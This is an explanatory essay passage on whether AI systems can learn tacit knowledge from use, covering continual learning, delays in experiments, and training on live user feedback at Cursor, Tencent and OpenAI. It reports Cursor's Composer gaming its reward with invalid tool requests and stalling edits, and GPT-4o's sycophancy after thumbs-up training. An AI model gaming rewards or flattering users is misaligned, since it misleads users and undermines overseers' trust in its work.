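Patel's argument about merging depends on models retaining what they learn through use, which he said they could not do when he wrote in June 2025. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and his main complaint was that, unlike his human editors, they did not improve. A model might learn his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

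He did not think notes would solve this. He compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often reverse an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

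Models still lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning after their developers release them. In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would release something under that name within a year, but that matching humans at it might take another five to ten years. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August, Patel (2026) still describes it as something to come. He says AI systems will not do whole jobs as competently as people while they have to rely on notes from one session to the next. Patel, the best-known advocate of merging, therefore expects rapid gains only after a breakthrough that he thinks will arrive in stages.

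According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that this gap is important, though Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sounded more hopeful in August 2025. Some researchers have started companies to work on it, including Silver, who left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. He aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The company was worth $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). The valuation shows that investors think the approach is promising, but it isn't evidence that the approach works.

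Models might do without continual learning in this sense if they could use a very long record of their work. A language model can already use anything in its context window, the text it takes in at one time, and a window large enough to hold six months of work might make an agent quite experienced. But the skill would then be in the record instead of the weights. The venture capital firm a16z calls such learning transient and argues that real learning requires a model to compress what it has seen into its weights. Pooling experience would also be harder, since every copy would have to take in the records of thousands of others.

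### Keeping old skills while adding new ones

A network uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that improves one can damage another. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. It lost most of what it had learned about adding one. Developers can avoid much of this by mixing all their training material, but a system that learns from daily work receives its material in sequence.

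Patel describes a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents would work and bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb it in batches. Developers could then mix in older material and check that the model could still do its earlier tasks before they released it. The lessons would reach the copies later, but a delay of a few weeks is short compared with an apprenticeship.

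In the essay on automated firms, Patel also suggests that developers might insert a particular insight by editing a model's weights directly. Such edits, like the one that changed where a model locates the Eiffel Tower, have had mixed results so far, and a skill is presumably harder to insert than a location.

Sutton is more confident. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports him saying that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. It keeps resetting a few of a network's least-used units so that they can learn something new. The algorithm was a response to a different problem, which is that networks trained for a long time gradually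 lose the ability to learn. The same ideas may also protect old skills, but keeping a network able to learn does not obviously stop it forgetting.

Merging copies is also difficult, because averaging weights that have changed in different ways may damage what each copy learned. Patel concedes that combining many separately updated versions "may be technically more challenging" than updating one, but he expects someone to solve the problem eventually.

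### Knowing how things turned out

Pooling also needs results that a machine can observe. Silver and Sutton think these are abundant, and give costs, error rates, sales, exam results and energy use as examples. They accept that no single number captures what a person wants, so they propose a second network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust the mix if the user is unhappy. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a great deal of learning.

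This plan is plausible for fitness. It is less clear how it would help the gravitational-wave physicists who decided to ignore a respectable-looking paper, because they never found out whether studying it would have been worthwhile, and so had no result to learn from. Users also notice some failures only after the system has been optimizing the wrong metric for some time. Silver and Sutton expect feedback to correct many such errors, but do not claim that it guarantees success.

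Even a clear result can be hard to learn from if it comes only once. Reinforcement learning often relies on comparing many attempts at the same task, but an agent at work usually can't send a customer a second version of an email to see whether it works better. In *Learning on the job*, a talk about training agents inside companies, Feng (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty with training on real work, since the interactions "cannot be replayed". Running many copies of an agent helps somewhat, because different copies may try different things with similar customers.

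### Whether a lesson from one site helps at another

Pooling experience helps only if the lessons from one workplace are useful in others. Patel accepts that they are for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to a company. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a new training process for every such task would cost more than it saved.

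He hopes for a system that learns from a little feedback, as a new employee does. Pooling experience could help with this indirectly. A model that had been the newcomer in 10,000 workplaces might be very good at working out what to ask on the first day, even if none of the answers carried over and it still had to ask about local details, such as which lathe was free.

Some developers would rather keep the knowledge local. The founders of the company Engram want each team to have its own model that trains constantly and stores the team's knowledge in its weights, as they explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. That could suit situated knowledge better than a single shared model, but other teams would not benefit from what each model learns. Separate models may also be expensive. Patel estimates that a set of weights runs efficiently only when producing thousands of pieces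 of text at once, so a large company could afford its own version, while an individual might use computing power 100 times less efficiently.

Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" also makes one complete shared model look less likely. According to the hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. If so, no single set of weights could hold the details of every workplace, and local copies would have to keep relearning them.

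### Permission to act and to learn

Copies of a model can gather experience only where people let them work, and developers can pool that experience only if customers agree. The rival laser laboratories of the 1970s might well have refused. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to firms that allow training on their work, and perhaps to deny their best models to firms that don't. Firms will have reason to resist, because a model that has learned their business will be costly to replace.

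Sharing weights also spreads bad lessons. Patel asks how developers would stop a user from deliberately teaching the shared model something malicious that would then reach every other user. Safety checks before release would also be less useful if the model changed every day. He suggests monthly or quarterly inspections of the companies instead. Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that such agents would need to earn a great deal of trust. If regulators or customers respond by requiring approval for each important action, the copies will learn more slowly.

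Some kinds of experience are scarce no matter how much the copies are allowed to do. The commenter who expected many copies to make up for slow learning gave war as an exception, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Other experience is plentiful but takes time to gather. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs real-world trials, which nobody can complete overnight, and they think such delays may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself.

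## The view that machines can learn it, but only at the world's pace

Silver and Sutton mention slow drug trials as a limit on an otherwise rapid process. Another group of writers treats such delays as central. They accept that machines can acquire tacit and situated knowledge, but doubt that more intelligence or more copies would remove most of the waiting. Ten thousand copies of a model could each plant an apple tree in a different soil and together learn far more about apple trees than any gardener, but they would still have to wait several years for the trees to bear fruit.

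The calculation that gave 10,000 copies 500 careers' worth of experience a year counts only working hours. A career of 40,000 hours also spans twenty years, during which the worker sees how earlier decisions turned out. Running more copies adds hours of experience but doesn't make those results arrive sooner, so after a year of work no copy has seen how its own bridge repairs hold up after ten winters.

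In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu and Venkatesh Narayanamurti, an emeritus professor at Harvard, apply this view to science. They think AI systems could capture part of a laboratory's unwritten knowledge through electronic notebooks and online discussion, but that robots will have to learn the rest by practising in the laboratory, much as doctoral students do. They expect this to take time, and don't say how much or why a machine would need as long as a student.

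### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei gives a fuller account of the delay in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay mostly about how much good AI could do. He imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on the risks of AI. He then asks what would still limit such a system.

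Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Beyond some point, more intelligence may likewise do little good unless a project also has more of something else.

Learning from experiments often takes time. Some laboratory procedures take days or weeks because bacteria and other cells grow at their own rate. Experiments on animals can take months, and those on people often take years. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence, because each depends on the results of the last. Amodei notes that these delays limit a model's learning whether what it learns goes into its weights or only into its context window.

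A project may also lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, the problem is more often data quality. Amodei once worked on measuring proteins in bulk, and the results did not show which types of cell the proteins came from.

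Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead, however clever the forecaster is. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days.

Amodei's other limits are physical laws and people. The human limits include legally required clinical trials, people's slowness to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. He thinks some of these constraints are wasteful, but he assumes that a well-behaved AI would not break laws or harm people to get round them.

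### Learning one organisation at a time

Amodei's examples come mostly from laboratories. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar case about workplaces. It compares two systems that improved through practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for improving the software. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much the cars could increase their driving in each round.

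Part of those two decades was probably spent waiting for better methods and faster chips, so the comparison doesn't measure how much caution alone slowed learning. But it does show why success in a game is a poor guide to how quickly a machine can learn tasks in which mistakes hurt people.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so an AI system can't learn this tacit knowledge passively. They expect developers will have to repeat the loop of use and improvement in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for more complex tasks. Privacy concerns or laws may also stop a hospital from sharing its records with an AI company. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, pooling will save less time than its advocates expect.

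Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can quickly discover new knowledge about people and societies. Testing a drug or an economic policy can harm those involved, and the two researchers think societies probably will not, and should not, allow such experiments to multiply rapidly for the sake of AI development.

Their historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electrification barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they rearranged the whole building around the production line, gave workers more freedom, and changed how they hired and trained them. Nobody could look up how to do this, so firms in many industries worked it out by experiment. The technology already worked, and the delay came largely from learning how to use it.

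### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing shows how much a fixed wait can matter. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains, because some parts of a program have to run one step at a time. Suppose a job takes one unit of time. A share p of it can go s times faster, so that part now takes p/s, while the remaining 1 − p takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

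1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Take a research cycle of ten weeks, in which scientists spend seven weeks reading, planning and analysing, and three weeks waiting for cells to grow. Here p is 0.7. An AI system that does the seven weeks' work ten times as fast cuts the cycle to 3.7 weeks, a gain of 2.7 times. If it works 100 times as fast, the cycle takes 3.07 weeks, and the gain is still only about 3.3 times. Even at unlimited speed, the three weeks of waiting remain, so the gain can never exceed

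1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first tenfold improvement. If waiting took up half the cycle, making everything else instantaneous would only double the pace. A tenfold gain would be possible only if waiting took up no more than a tenth of the cycle.

This calculation covers one cycle and treats the wait as fixed. A whole project usually needs several rounds, where a round means choosing trials, running them, reading the results and updating. Each round takes at least as long as its latency, the time from an action to a result that the system can learn from. So a project that depends on a chain of rounds takes at least

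number of rounds × latency

Twelve rounds of the ten-week cycle take 120 weeks. If everything except growing the cells were instantaneous, they would still take 36. To improve on that, researchers would have to run fewer rounds, shorten the time the cells take to grow, or learn more in the same 36 weeks.

### Getting round the wait

Running more projects at once is the simplest way to get more results in the same period. Amdahl's law, as used here, limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many can finish in a year. If a laboratory cuts its cycle from ten weeks to three and runs three independent projects where it used to run one, it gets ten times as many results a year. Amodei relies on this because he thinks many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another. Parallel trials also suit screening, since 1,000 cell cultures treated with different chemicals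 grow no more slowly than one.

Running trials in parallel helps much less when each trial needs the result of the one before. It also helps little when there is only one subject to study, as when a company wants to know how its own staff will respond to a reorganisation. In medicine it helps partly. A trial that must record a certain number of heart attacks will finish sooner with more patients, but no number of patients can show in one year what a drug does after ten.

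Choosing better experiments reduces the number of rounds. Amodei suggests in a footnote that AI might learn more from a first round, so that the second could focus on the important questions. Suppose one of 1,000 connections in a circuit is faulty. An engineer who checks them one by one may need nearly 1,000 tests, but one who can test half of the remaining circuit each time needs only ten. In the cell example, halving the number of rounds would cut the project from 36 weeks to 18.

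This works when the experimenter can list the possible causes and the results are clear. The TEA laser's builders had not listed the length of its lead as a possible cause. A cleverer physicist might have thought of it, so intelligence probably helps more with identifying causes than with waiting for cells to grow.

Simulation goes further and replaces the physical trial with a calculation. AlphaZero could learn in hours because the rules of chess are exact and a computer can play by them quickly. Engineers can simulate many circuits for a similar reason, but a simulation contains only what somebody put into it. A circuit diagram normally treats a wire as having no inductance, so a simulated TEA laser based on the diagram alone would have fired even with the capacitor on the bench. Robots that practise in simulation often do worse on physical hardware for related reasons.

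Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, will predict a drug's effects in people more accurately, so that fewer clinical trials are needed. But researchers would first need results from people to check the predictions. Tests on old records can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records, this input revealed which patients doctors had already identified, but it could not help detect sepsis before a doctor did.

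Sometimes people can redesign the process to remove the wait. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, much faster than usual, and Amodei argues that about two months would have been enough. He attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, since researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. If AI produced drugs with large effects, trials could be smaller and approval quicker. Researchers might also find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they can now learn only from live animals.

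Redesign works best when the delay is administrative, or when a quick measurement can replace a slow one. Amodei would like a reliable biological marker of ageing, so that researchers could test treatments without following people for decades. But they could be sure of the marker only after seeing whether people with better readings lived longer. He concedes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within five to ten years, people might not know it yet. In workplaces, the redesign itself is often the slow part, as the factory owners found.

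A commenter on a forum copy of *Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident most of Amodei's bottlenecks are unavoidable. This is a fair objection to treating today's delays as permanent, but it gives no reason to expect any particular delay to end soon.

### Five years or several decades

Amodei agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the outside world limits what intelligence can do, but he expects much faster change. He guesses that powerful AI would make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. These views are consistent because a chain of experiments that takes three years can't finish in one, however many other chains run in parallel. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social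 effects of AI to take decades.

Part of the difference is that Amodei mainly describes discovery, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe use. AI could find a treatment in five years, and hospitals could take another twenty to learn to use it well. Amodei's five to ten years start only when powerful AI exists. He also chose a favourable field, because he thinks people generally adopt new medicines once they are available, which is not true of every technology.

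They disagree mainly about whether greater intelligence can shorten the delays. Amodei expects the outside world to hold AI back heavily at first, and then expects AI to find more and more ways around the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the important obstacles are outside the AI system's control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

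Amodei bases his case on the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, arguably accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, sometimes on small budgets. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. He concludes that talent is scarcer than time for experiments. He may be right about CRISPR, but researchers who succeed repeatedly may also have unusually skilled hands and a well-run laboratory, and a model would have to acquire those advantages by practice.

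The case for slow diffusion has a different weakness, which is that the words "should be" make it partly a recommendation, and governments or firms under competitive pressure may not follow it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects both slow diffusion and strict speed limits in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Members of the group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, as they explain in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor published in Asterisk.

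Faster AI research would not by itself supply the missing tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that the superintelligence in *AI 2027* develops in relative isolation in a research laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from feedback between research and use. An isolated system could run many software experiments a day and still know nothing about how a particular hospital ward handles a night shift. It might learn this faster once it was working there, because it would be better at asking questions and designing trials. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for something like this in a footnote, where they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

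The evidence so far favours Amodei's view when the delay exists because nobody has found a faster method, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view when other people have to agree to a change and learn to work with it. Amodei expects AI to be good at finding faster methods. Many jobs involve both kinds of delay. For example, a hospital might get a faster blood test within a year and then spend five years deciding who may act on the result.

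In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument about slow diffusion in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, but did not extend it to misuse. They pointed out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. The attacker also needs no regulator's approval, though an attack that depends on laboratory craft would still require a person or machine to learn that craft.

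## Whether mass use gives software agents feedback they can learn from

Software products avoid many of the delays found in laboratories and clinics. A programmer accepts or dismisses a suggested line of code within seconds, and a popular product collects millions of these reactions a day. If models can learn quickly from pooled experience in any field, they should be able to do so in software.

### From a reaction to a new model

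A company that trains a model on live use repeats a cycle:

1. The product records what the user asked for, what the model did and what the user did next.
2. Software infers from the record whether the model succeeded.
3. It turns that verdict into a reward, or into an example for the model to imitate.
4. Training software adjusts the model's weights.
5. The company tests the new version for lost skills and bad behaviour.
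6. If the version passes, the company releases it and starts recording again.

The second step, telling whether the agent's work was good, is usually the hardest. Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up, are easy to interpret, but many users never give one. Implicit signals come from things people do anyway, such as keeping an edit or rephrasing a question. They are plentiful but ambiguous, since someone who stops asking may be satisfied or may have given up. Verified outcomes, such as a test that passes or a fault that stays fixed for a month, don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they can miss things people care about. For example, code can pass every test and be unreadable.

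Users often explain what was wrong with an answer in their follow-up messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on these messages without first reducing them to a score. The method compares the model's original answer with how the model would have answered if it had seen the user's next message. Training a model this way on real conversations made it better at following instructions on standard benchmarks, without weakening its other abilities.

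### Cursor's live training

The best-documented product is Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and it runs every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. By September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

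0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will stay silent when p is lower.

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes its choices partly at random. The weights move in the direction given by the average of

R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gave to that action. ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. The formula works only if the actions come from the current version of the model. So after each update, Cursor had to release the new version and collect new reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours a round.

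The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures refer to the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed:

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

So the improvement came mainly from dropping suggestions that users would have rejected. Knowing when to interrupt is a modest kind of tacit knowledge, but few programmers could write it down.

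*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar cycle for Composer, Cursor's agent for longer programming tasks. Cursor had trained Composer mostly in simulated coding environments, but the team found it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Live training avoids this problem by using real people. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (short fragments of text) from users' sessions and takes about five hours, including tests to check whether Composer has lost any skills.

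Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3% less for a response. The first two gains are small, and Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor's live training also refines models that already contain a great deal of knowledge. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and its successor both start from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot has published.

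Composer also learned to game its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

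Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will react badly to cheating. This argument applies only to cheating that users notice and dislike.

### Learning from what users kept

When a user rejects a suggestion, the company learns that the model was wrong, but not what would have been right. The user's correction often contains that information. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe training the code-completion model in Tencent's CodeBuddy on the code that programmers ended up with.

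When the model offers a completion, the software saves the code immediately before and after the gap. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding code, the software treats whatever now fills the gap as the right answer. A second language model shortens this answer to something a person could check in seconds. Filters then remove faulty code, passwords and personal data, and the completion model learns to produce the cleaned answer. The model can in this way learn to follow unwritten house rules that the programmer may have had in mind.

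Over five months of use within Tencent Cloud, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside the company accepted 37.6% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.0% for a model trained only on conventional data. This is good evidence for pooling feedback, because what the model learned from one company's programmers also helped people elsewhere, although common programming languages are a favourable case.

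It is less clear how much of the gain came from accumulating experience. During the five months, the team kept improving how it selected and cleaned the examples, and it trained mainly on a fixed set of 50,000. CodeBuddy's more than 10,000 daily users made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day, so the set was equivalent in size to less than 2% of one day's requests. Choosing good examples may have mattered more than having many, though in a separate test on Python code, results generally improved as the set grew from 30,000 to 200,000.

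The share of all code that the model wrote rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, a much smaller increase than that in the acceptance rate. Like Cursor's model, this one may have improved partly by learning when to suggest nothing, since its training set included examples where the right answer was blank.

Code completion is unusually well suited to learning from use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning is more common in working products where the same decision comes up repeatedly and feedback is frequent. Even in those products, companies usually let it control only one narrow component. Many papers that claim "real-world" results report only simulations or tests on old data.

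### Passing on the habits of the best workers

A model can also learn from records of people doing a job well or badly. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a tool that suggested replies to customer-support workers at a large American software firm. Its developers had trained a version of OpenAI's GPT on past chats, labelled with results such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. They also marked the chats handled by the firm's top performers. Those workers often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, and the chats record this habit.

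The study covered 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, and 3 million chats. The firm gave the tool to 1,636 of the workers, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. Workers received it at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each worker's results with the change among colleagues who did not yet have it.

Workers solved 15% more problems an hour on average with the tool, and less skilled or less experienced workers solved about 30% more. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave these figures as 14% and 34% in the 2023 working paper.) Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled workers solved no more problems than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. One would expect this pattern if the tool was mostly passing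 on what the best workers already knew.

The tool also gave workers links to the firm's technical documents, so part of the gain may have come from finding written information faster. Habits seem to have spread as well, since less skilled workers began to write more like skilled ones, and workers who had used the tool kept some of their gains when it broke down. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, treats this productivity gain as established but describes the evidence as only "consistent with" the spread of good practice.

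People still ran every conversation and followed only 38% of the model's suggestions, so the study can't show that the model could have done the job alone. The technology is now very old, though, and a current model might well learn more from the same chats.

A successful tool could also reduce the supply of good examples to learn from. Over time, the top workers followed more of the tool's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best workers contribute fewer replies of their own, later versions of the model may be worse at solving new problems.

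### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the problem.

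OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The formal evaluations generally looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the measurements and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers had noticed a real problem that they could not fully explain and that did not show up in the measurements. OpenAI has since said that it will let such judgements block a release even when the measurements look good.

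In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

Lowe's warning seems right for personal advice but too strong for code. A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion often finds out within minutes, when the program fails, but someone who gives a thumbs-up to an answer that calls a reckless plan brilliant may not discover the mistake for a year.

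### Preferences that people cannot spell out

Developers could try to avoid the flaws of ratings by writing down criteria for a good answer and rewarding the model for meeting them. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much written criteria would leave out. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, coding, law and fiction. People had already made these judgements for their own purposes, for example when accepting a paper, awarding a prize or voting for a joke.

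For each task, the researchers trained models of three kinds to predict which texts people had preferred:

- The **verifiable** model used only checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests.
- The **articulable** model added criteria written in words, such as "compares to appropriate baselines", with a language model judging whether each text met them.
- The **full** model learned directly from the texts and the judgements, so it could pick up preferences that nobody had described.

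The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a preferred text above one that people had passed over. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, so they calculated the share of predictable preference that written criteria capture as

(articulable score − 0.5) / (full score − 0.5)

For votes on short stories on Reddit, the articulable model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria therefore captured 0.165 of the full model's 0.292, or about 57%. Spangher and colleagues estimate that removing irrelevant cues, which might include the time of day when someone posted a story, would lower the full model's score towards 0.73. At 0.73, the share would be about 72%.

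Written criteria failed to capture some of what people preferred in every field. They missed more than a third of it on some tasks in peer review and creative writing, and up to 28% even in coding and 26% in mathematics. On a mathematics forum, automated checks of correctness barely predicted which answer a questioner would accept. A company that rewarded its agents only for verified outcomes would miss much of what its users wanted.

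Experts' picks, such as prizes, were the easiest to capture in written criteria, and crowd votes were the hardest. The unexplained share also tended to grow with the number of people involved in a judgement. Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but do not claim to have shown that the unexplained share is tacit knowledge. They ruled out several other explanations, including too few criteria and models too weak to apply them.

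These results suggest that mass feedback can teach a model preferences that no rulebook contains. They are also partial evidence against the claim that a model must take part in a community to acquire its standards. When the articulable and full models disagreed about which academic paper would be cited more, the full model was right 4.4 times as often, although it had never taken part in the academic community. But predicting which papers will be popular is easier than deciding which strange paper deserves attention. Popularity is also not the same as quality, and the criteria that predicted citations agreed only weakly with those that predicted prizes.

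Training directly on people's reactions also gives developers no way to separate good unstated preferences from bad ones. A liking for flattery is as hard to put into words as a taste in short stories, and a model can learn both from the same thumbs-up.

### Users who cannot see the result

Some users approve of bad work because they are polite or cannot check it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how much damage this can do. In his experiments, a small language model did shopping tasks in a simulated online shop each day, then trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

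When the judge used the true result, the model's exam score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose and then fell back. Kongsilp also tried a separate model that judged success from the shopper's reaction. With one version of this judge, three out of five runs collapsed after the first night because it had counted one to three polite farewells as successes. In one case, the shopper had bought nothing but thanked the agent warmly for trying.

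A stricter version first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict. Four out of five runs stayed near the top score for two weeks, but then they declined too, scoring between 9 and 22 by day 60. Their lessons were still nearly all correct, but there were few of them, which Kongsilp thinks is why the skill faded.

Reading users' reactions correctly does not help an agent if the users are misinformed. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database, so they didn't know whether the agent had changed their booking. In 80% of the exchanges the model learned from, it had failed but the customer had thanked it.

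The collapses may not occur in large commercial models, because Kongsilp used very small models and designed the simulated shoppers himself. The shopping model also learned little except to complete a purchase. After two weeks of training scored on the true result, it did so on 99% of exam tasks, up from 19%, but the products it bought matched the requests no better than before. The problem of uninformed customers is more general, because a user's reaction cannot contain information that the user lacks. An airline could solve it by checking its own database, but a company that offers legal advice often has nothing comparable to check.

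Skilled users can also leave a misleading record. Dong and colleagues note that a programmer's final code may be a temporary workaround, which their method would treat as the right answer.

### Outcomes that arrive months later

Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit, which makes a five-hour cycle possible. At that speed, Cursor could run about 1,750 rounds a year, compared with two if it had to wait six months in each round to see whether the code was still easy to maintain.

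Cursor could keep releasing versions while it waited for results, and still receive some every day. But at one version every five hours, each result would concern a model about 875 versions old. The policy gradient method needs reactions to the current model, so late results would be much harder to use. They might be more useful as tests, or as examples of good and bad work for training a later model.

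Long delays also make it harder to tell which action caused a result. Dong and colleagues have so far worked with sessions that last minutes or hours. They expect difficulty with projects that take weeks, because many suggestions and human changes will have contributed to the final code. Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about moderately longer tasks, because they expect feedback to become rarer but clearer when users judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

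A company could reward early signs that predict the later outcome, and an edit still in place at the end of the afternoon is already one such sign. As with a marker of ageing, the company would have to check the sign against the later outcome. It would have to repeat the check, because a model under training may learn to produce the sign without the outcome, as Composer did when it avoided penalties by making broken requests.

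### Data that customers keep to themselves

Most experience from use never reaches a training system. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that the servers where companies train models typically cannot access the environments where customers use them, so the experience is "simply discarded". With permission, a company could overcome this technical obstacle by recording sessions, as Cursor and Tencent do.

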